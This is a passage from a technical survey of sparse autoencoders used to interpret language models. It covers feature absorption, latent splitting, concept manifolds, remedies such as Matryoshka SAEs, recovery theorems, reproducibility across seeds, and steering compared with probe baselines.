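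A strong penalty can also remove the narrow concepts altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when representing a family of concepts by its shared direction alone gives a lower loss. If k members of the family are active and each adds its own component of size α, this happens once the penalty weight exceeds α²k/(k − 1). One way to understand the formula is that a single broad latent avoids the penalty on k − 1 latents but leaves an error of α² for each active member. With two active members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one, as in a sentence about a labrador, the broad latent does not reduce the penalty, so the narrow one always gives a lower loss.

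### A condition on any two latents

Dorrell derives a more general rule for non-negative codes with an L1 penalty: in an optimal code, no latent fires only while another one is active. Let c be the cosine between the dictionary directions of latents A and B. If both are silent on at least one input, the rule for the pair is

largest value of B while A is silent ≥ (1 − c) × average value of B over all inputs

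If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B never fires without A, so the left side is zero. The inequality then holds only if c is 1, when the two directions are identical. A dictionary with a complete "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent is therefore never optimal, whatever the angle between them.

The factor 1 − c comes from lowering "dog" slightly whenever "labrador" fires and adding the missing amount of the dog direction to the labrador direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This reduces the activity on "dog" but lengthens the labrador direction by c times that amount. Because directions must have a fixed length, "labrador" has to fire more strongly to compensate, so the net reduction in activity is proportional to 1 − c. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", this change would push "dog" below zero on those inputs, which a non-negative code doesn't allow.

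Splitting and absorption both satisfy the rule because their latents never fire together. Splitting gives every breed its own latent, while absorption gives only some breeds their own and uses one more latent for all the remaining dogs.

Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary doesn't give a clean "dog" latent either, because an optimal "dog" latent must then include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Dorrell shows this using a related condition on the reconstruction errors. The condition is less strict for features that vary widely while the existing latents are inactive, much like the range independence that separates factors in linear codes.

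Dorrell tested the two-latent rule on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, giving 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs tested with a lower frequency cut-off.

The rule sometimes failed when Dorrell used the SAE on data it had not been trained for. It had no failures on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, 146 pairs failed at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10.

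The failures show how a latent's role can change with the data. In English text, one latent responded to foreign words, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, this latent fired almost everywhere, so a latent for grammatical words such as "as" and "like" fired only when the foreign-word latent was active. In another case, a latent for stray spaces and one that fired on islands and beaches never fired together on ordinary web text. In Python code, the second latent fired on nested indentation, and only when the first was active.

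The result on the training data agrees with the theory but is fairly weak evidence for it. A pair can pass because of a single token on which B fires strongly while A is silent, so a hierarchy with only one exception may go unnoticed. Failures were also rare on unfamiliar data, which suggests that most pairs of latents would pass however the SAE had been trained. The rule is more useful as a warning sign, because a failure indicates that the dictionary no longer fits the data.

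### Why splitting has no natural end

Suppose an input lies at (3, 4) from the SAE's offset, and the dictionary has one unit-length latent along each axis. The code then has an L1 norm of 7. A new unit-length latent pointing directly at the input would reduce this to 5, the length of the vector. Whenever two latents with different directions reconstruct an input together, a single latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it with a smaller L1 norm.

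With enough latents, the best L1 code activates at most one latent for each input. Inputs on the same *ray*, a half-line starting at the offset, can share a latent because they differ only in strength, and inputs very close to the offset need none. Dorrell concludes that splitting can continue until every ray of data has its own latent. In a simulation with cross-shaped data, only 4 of the 30 latents became active, one for each arm. Antipodal pairs are the one-dimensional case, since a line has only two directions.

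When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the best offset is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Adding a latent stops helping once every input's remaining error is below a length set by the penalty.

Real SAEs are far from this limit. A language model's activations combine many properties in many different proportions, and even an SAE with millions of latents activates dozens of them per token. The result also describes ideal codes under an L1 penalty, which an encoder may not reach. But it means that nothing in this objective stops latents from splitting further once they match the concepts people would name. The split of base64 into digits and letters is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

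### Days, years and colors

Some concepts vary continuously instead of falling into separate categories. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied several of these in Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different days, years, temperatures, ages or colors and examined the activations at layer 19. The days of the week formed a loop, and the colors lay on a curved surface with hue changing around it. The paper calls these shapes *manifolds*, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

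The shapes also affected the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the probabilities of the relevant next words changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents that span the space containing the loop, and vary their strengths with position on the loop. Or it can *tile* the loop, with each latent covering one stretch.

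The L1 penalty favors tiling. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the offset. Two antipodal pairs of latents, one along each axis, can reconstruct every day with an average L1 of 1.27. Seven latents, one for each day, reduce this to 1. If a concept can take any position on the circle, the L1 is highest halfway between two neighbouring latents. This maximum is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.11 with seven and 1.04 with twelve, so adding latents keeps lowering it, but by less each time.

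Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two in practice. They trained five kinds of SAE, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK, and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Individual latents covered overlapping stretches of the shape, and several were often largely redundant. The researchers call this mixture *dilution*.

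When the inputs were years, many latents tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. People would probably find a latent for years ending in 7 easy to recognise, but they could not tell from its top inputs that the network arranges years along a curve, with 1987 close to 1988.

In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, about four of which appeared in each input, small groups of latents captured the shapes best when the SAE also used about four latents per input. Sparser codes broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and denser ones spread them over redundant latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an L0 below the true value makes latents mix features.

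Bhalla and colleagues then tried to group the latents that cover different parts of the same concept. They fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which rarely do, after allowing for how often each one fires. Without labels, it found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by their dictionary directions worked poorly, since two latents for neighbouring stretches of a concept need not point in similar directions. However, the comparison of grouping methods used only three concepts, with three latents for each, and the researchers consider such regrouping unreliable.

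### Training against the gaps

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using a loss that summed five reconstruction errors. The first error measured how well each activation could be rebuilt using only the first 2,048 latents, the second using the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

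Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador". If "dog" does not fire on a labrador, the small dictionary reconstructs none of the labrador's vector, (1, 1), and the squared error is 2. If "dog" fires at strength 1, the error falls to 1. The extra error penalizes "dog" for not firing on the labrador, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the labrador without it.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer. Its automated interpretability scores were about the same, which is more evidence that these scores are hardly sensitive to absorption.

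For a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

The nested errors protect a broad latent only if it comes early enough in the order. If "dog" and "labrador" are both among the first 2,048 latents, all five errors include both, and the old incentive remains. The method doesn't solve the problem of curved concepts either, since Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Matryoshka SAEs too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that useful features found at one sparsity level may not reappear at another.

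Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they use *matching pursuit*, an older sparse coding method that picks latents one at a time. The encoder finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. The remainder is always at right angles to the direction just used. This suits hierarchies in which broad and narrow concepts are perpendicular but concepts at the same level, such as two breeds, may overlap.

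Costa and colleagues report that, on artificial hierarchies of this kind, their SAE preserved the structure within and between levels, while the existing types they tested, including one trained with a hierarchical objective, did not. The number of latents can also vary after training, and an extra step never increases the error. But the encoder alone does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains the direction halfway between "dog" and "labrador", that direction matches a labrador best, so the first step selects it and leaves nothing for the "dog" latent to represent.

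Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, they square its activations, add them up and take the square root. In the batch of 100 tokens, a complete "dog" latent has a value of √25, or 5, and "labrador" has √5, or 2.24, for a total of 7.24. With absorption, the values are 4.47 and 3.16, for a total of 7.63. This penalty is therefore lower without absorption, whereas the ordinary L1 was higher.

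To avoid merging unrelated latents, the penalty applies only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and is multiplied by the squared cosine between their directions, so it is zero for perpendicular directions. The table shows averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100. The overlap column gives the average cosine between a latent and its most similar neighbour. A prediction score of 1 would mean that replacing the activations with their reconstructions left the model's predictions unchanged. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises overlapping directions regardless of activity.

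| Method | Absorption rate | Overlap | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

The consistency penalty cut absorption by about two thirds without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka had a lower absorption rate in Jin and colleagues' own figures, both here and on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.041), although they write that their method achieves the lowest. They set Matryoshka aside because it reconstructs less well, but the difference in prediction score is only about 0.003. Their method did have the lowest rate on Qwen3-8B, where even the ordinary SAE absorbed less than 1 percent.

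Their mathematical guarantee that the sum of the batch values rises with further absorption applies only once the narrow latent has taken over a large enough share of the broad feature. This condition held for 88.1 percent of the absorbing pairs they checked. They warn that the penalty might also suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build parent and child latents into the model itself. Earlier searches for hierarchies looked for latents that fire only when another does. Absorption hides this pattern, because the "labrador" latent fires only when the "dog" latent does not. Cao and colleagues therefore also require parent and child to be linked in how they reconstruct the activation, and report that their SAE learns many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs do.

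### What a label leaves out

Someone who looked up latent 6510 would see a list of words that begin with S and label the latent "starts with S". The label would fit nearly every word on the list. As a classifier, the latent had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But the list would not include the word "short", and that omission would be hard to notice.

No SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested matched the linear probes at recognising first letters. Letter latents in very sparse codes tended to have few false alarms but many misses, while those in denser codes had the opposite problem. Tian and colleagues also found more misses in sparser codes, and absorption may be one cause.

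The gaps may include familiar cases, because a word can be absorbed only if another latent covers it, and a narrow concept is more likely to get its own latent if it is common or distinctive. A latent labelled "deception" could therefore miss a familiar kind of lie that has its own latent. Switching off the "deception" latent would not remove that kind of lie, just as switching off latent 6510 would not remove the first letter of "short".

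To find such gaps, researchers need examples chosen independently of the latent. This is easy for first letters, because a word's spelling gives the correct label. For a concept like deception, researchers must first collect and label examples by hand, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

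## Whether the directions found are the network's own, and whether they are useful

Researchers may claim that a latent is coherent, faithful or useful. A latent is coherent if people can recognise what the inputs that activate it have in common. It is faithful if it matches a variable the network uses in its own computation. It is useful if it helps with a task, such as detecting a kind of text or steering a model's output. Good evidence that a latent is coherent is not evidence that it is faithful or useful.

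Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary input, but later layers do use it, and a positive value would make the model write French. A latent that follows the first coordinate is coherent, because it would pass any test with human judges, but it is not faithful, because the network does not use that coordinate.

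On the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), French text scores 0.71 and English text scores 0. Raising an English text's score to 0.71 moves its activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the model starts writing French. The edit works, but through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, published by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, and conclude that a successful edit does not identify the mechanism the model normally uses. An edit can also miss a feature that the network does use, because removing the feature may change nothing if a second pathway carries the same information.

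### What the recovery theorems assume

A proof that SAEs recover the features stored in an activation would partly settle whether the directions are the network's own, though the network may not use every feature it stores. But the existing proofs assume that each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions. Donoho and Stodden's conditions for unique parts don't apply to SAEs, because they require a dictionary without negative entries.

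Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simplified SAE with no biases and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assumed that the true features are non-negative and independent. If no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and the chance of any one feature being active shrinks towards zero, the true directions give the lowest possible error. If there are also exactly as many latents as features, no other dictionary does as well.

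With less sparsity, recovery can fail. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions are active at 1.0 and 0.8. The activation along their shared axis is 0.2, so the SAE gives the first feature a value of 0.2 and the second a value of 0. A better SAE would not help, because the activation would be the same if only the first feature were active, at 0.2.

Both conditions are restrictive. A space with d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions if no two have a positive cosine. An activation of 768 numbers could therefore hold at most 1,536 such features, whereas SAEs for activations of that size often have more than 16,000 latents. Tang and colleagues allow positive cosines, but their guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be informative as the number of features or the largest cosine grows. They show that, with n features and a largest cosine of M, the true dictionary's error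 is at most n²M² times the error of reconstructing nothing. For 1,000 features and a largest cosine of 0.1, that factor is 10,000.

Their analysis also requires each feature to be active on at most 1/n of inputs, so on average no more than one feature is active per input. Practical SAEs use dozens of latents per token, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated about 200 for two small language models.

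Zhou and Klindt allow several features to be active at once. If every input has at most k active features, they require that no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels to zero. This ensures that different codes give different activations, because if two codes with at most k active entries gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that cancels. In the triangle used earlier to illustrate superposition, any two directions are independent but all three sum to zero, so the condition holds only for k = 1.

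This condition makes the code unique once the directions are known, but finding the directions is a separate problem. The theorem also requires the network to have enough dimensions for its task. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally not a linear function of the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also limits the number of active features per input. It identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data, without assuming that the total number is known.

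### Where training can get stuck

Even if the true dictionary has the lowest error, training may stop at a different one. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are never active together, and an SAE with two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has the dictionary direction (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead. The SAE reconstructs both inputs as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1. The correct dictionary would have an error of zero, but small changes to the weights don't lead to it, because the first latent already does as well as any single latent could and the second receives no gradient.

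A live latent that followed one feature and ignored the other would also leave a total error of 1, so the objective does not favour it over the mixed one. Tang and colleagues prove that such *spurious minima* are common. One exists for every way an encoder can divide the features into groups, as long as at least one group contains several features. Reinitialising dead latents helps training escape these minima, and it lowered the final error of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

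A lower error still doesn't prove that a dictionary has recovered the true directions. When there are more latents than features, some dictionaries in their model have zero error but contain none of those directions.

SAEs can also succeed where the theorems don't guarantee success. Tang and colleagues built artificial data from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time, ten times as many as their analysis allows. A TopK SAE still recovered 85 percent of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, though this may be due more to tuning than to the methods themselves. Fixing some latents to known feature directions raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 88 percent, but in a real network researchers would first have to find those directions.

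Real activations break several of the usual assumptions. A labrador is always a dog, so these two features are not independent. Some latents track properties that nearly every token has, such as its position in the sentence, so they are not sparse. Days and colors lie on curves and surfaces instead of single directions. No practical SAE reconstructs its input exactly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that researchers can rarely verify assumptions such as linearity, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. They prove, without assuming linearity, that one can still separate the factors shared by two groups of observed variables from those that affect only one group. But their proof requires an invertible map from factors to observations, which rules out storing more features than there are dimensions.

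### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Researchers can't compare an SAE with a language model's true features, which are unknown, but they can train it again from a different random seed. If the two runs produce different features, at least one of them has not produced a complete list of the network's features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if both the encoder directions and the dictionary directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42 percent on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents. Agreement fell as the dictionary became wider or more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training.

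They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 percent of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, so the nine SAEs together had roughly 100,000 latents that only one run found. Many of these were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. The closest match to this latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, often in other languages.

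Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent *stable* if at least 95 percent of the other runs had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and *unstable* if at most 5 percent did. They found that 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. The comparable figure from Paulo and Belrose is 42 percent, though their SAEs were wider and were trained on a different model, and their latents had to match in the encoder too.

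A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly generous threshold, because two directions about 45 degrees apart count as matching.

The type of SAE matters a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues report these results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
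| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The older L1 method is much more reproducible than TopK, but it reconstructs less well for the same number of active latents. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose an SAE. TopK becomes more stable as k falls, but setting k below the true number of active features makes latents mix features. If every run mixes them in the same way, the dictionary will be reproducible even though its latents don't match the true features.

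### What the unstable latents are

Individual unstable latents contribute less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable latents and four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automated explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

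The unstable latents are not simply noise, though, because together they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, and a smaller part than the stable latents do. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region but divide it differently, which would be the old rotation problem on a small scale.

They checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was fairly similar across runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

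Stability also distinguishes trained from untrained networks. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though many of the explanations still scored well.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way in practice to divide up the activations, but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model truly uses. A coherent latent that reappears in most runs is fair evidence of some structure in the network, but failing to find a latent for deception, for example, in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the next seed might produce one. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so resemblances between its latents at different layers may partly reflect the shared starting point.

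### The same dictionary with different codes

Two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, but have encoders that activate different latents on some inputs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, such an alternative encoder always exists.

They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly the same on every run. Any code that uses only the latents active on either of two typical inputs must have nearly the same length as its reconstruction, which requires those latents' directions to be almost at right angles. The error must also be low, and the latents must occur in varied combinations, with no two always appearing together. Nested concepts such as dog and labrador violate this last requirement.

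Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on activations from Pythia-160M. They allowed negative values, as in AbsTopK, then added a penalty on overlapping directions, and then replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
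| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.909 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.906 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.907 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.908 |

The overlap column gives the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For TopK, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in both runs. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. On a vision network, however, the increase was too small to change the rounded overlap of 0.52, so the benefit may not be general.

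The five-step encoder's codes were almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data. On real activations, it had the best reconstruction but the least stable codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it on such data. Probing accuracy hardly changed in any version, so more stable codes did not make better predictors. They were not necessarily more readable either, because judges often found the two sides of a signed latent unrelated.

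### Steering known concepts

When sentences are artificial, researchers can know every concept in them in advance. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 English sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and also tested public SAEs.

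The SAEs did well by the usual measures of disentanglement. Most latents carried information about only one concept, and a simple classifier using all the latents could recover every concept almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. Linear probes trained on labelled examples matched the concepts much more closely than any single latent did, unless two concepts were very strongly correlated in the training data.

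Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by setting the latent that correlated best with each concept to five times its maximum activation. They measured the effect on every concept in the final layer. The latents usually pushed their own concept in the right direction, but also pushed others. To measure selectivity, the researchers divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all unrelated ones.

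For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, average selectivity was 0.25 to 0.29, depending on how correlated the concepts were. A score of 0.25 means the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. Each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. TopK SAEs did better, at 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma and 0.53 to 0.84 on Pythia.

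Mueller and colleagues tested whether latents interfere with each other by steering two at once. The result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so each latent's own direction must affect several concepts, even if the latent responds to only one. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may exaggerate the effects on other concepts, since such activations never occur in normal use.

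### Comparisons with simple baselines

The practical case for SAEs depends on what they are compared with. For prediction, the natural comparison is a probe on the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that seem to conflict. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE latents from Gemma beat a baseline that used only the activation of the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues studied *sparse probing*, which predicts a label from a small number of latents. They added a stronger baseline that could use attention to combine the activations of all the tokens. This reduced the apparent advantage of SAE probes that pooled latents over the whole text, because some of that advantage had come from using more of the text rather than from sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies differ in other ways too, so the baseline may not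 explain the whole disagreement.

For steering, the usual alternative is difference-in-means, which did about as well as AbsTopK in the earlier safety experiment. AxBench, a large-scale 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for detecting and steering concepts. Mueller and colleagues say its results and those of another benchmark suggest that SAEs are generally worse than simple supervised methods such as probes and difference-in-means.

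Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result in a newer comparison on CLaS-Bench, which Gurgurov and colleagues published in 2026. The benchmark tests whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while keeping its answers relevant. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

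### Choosing latents by what they do

Defenders of SAEs reply that many steering tests used the wrong latents. Researchers usually pick the latent that responds most strongly to a concept in the input. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. According to Mueller and colleagues, Arad's team found almost no overlap between the latents that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

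*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) offers some independent support. Liu and Deng used the model's weights, not the texts that activate a latent, to calculate which output tokens the latent's dictionary direction makes more likely. A latent passed if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose.

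In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed, but more than half did in the last layer. A similar test of which input tokens a latent responds to gave the opposite pattern, with high pass rates in the early layers and almost no passes after the first third of the model. Early latents seem better at detecting tokens and late ones at producing them, so a good label for an early latent may be of little help in steering with it.

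Liu and Deng then switched off latents that had passed the test and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. In 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparable latent that had failed. This confirms that the latents affect the output, but it is not a very demanding check, especially in late layers, because subtracting a direction that promotes a token should lower that token's score almost by definition.

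Better selection also requires information about the concept to be steered, and the baselines should then have that information too. The choice of prompt can matter just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B in which classification improved by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

### Why word embeddings seemed to get a better bargain

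Sparse word embeddings became more readable with little loss in performance. NNSE matched the best SVD model, and SPINE stayed close to dense vectors on most tasks. SAEs look worse, but partly because researchers expect different things of them.

The classifiers in the SPINE experiments could use all 1,000 dimensions. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE codes also keep most of the information when a classifier can use all the latents. Accuracy falls when a single latent has to represent a whole concept, which the SPINE experiments did not require.

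The codes are also used by different models. The SPINE experiments used a new classifier trained on the sparse vectors, which could adapt to whatever information the vectors had lost. The later layers of a language model were trained on the original activations, and they do not adapt when these are replaced with a reconstruction that lacks a tenth of the variance. Steering can avoid this loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latents, D(z′ − z), to the original activation, which preserves the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

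SPINE was compared with other vectors learned without labels. SAEs also learn without labels, but they are now also compared with probes and steering directions built from labelled examples of the concept being tested. An SAE has a latent for that concept only if training for reconstruction and sparsity happened to produce one. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise starting with a probe if the target is known, and see more value in SAEs for exploring a model without a fixed target. A researcher may find a latent for a concept that nobody had thought to label, and can then collect examples and train a probe, which may well detect the concept better than the latent does.
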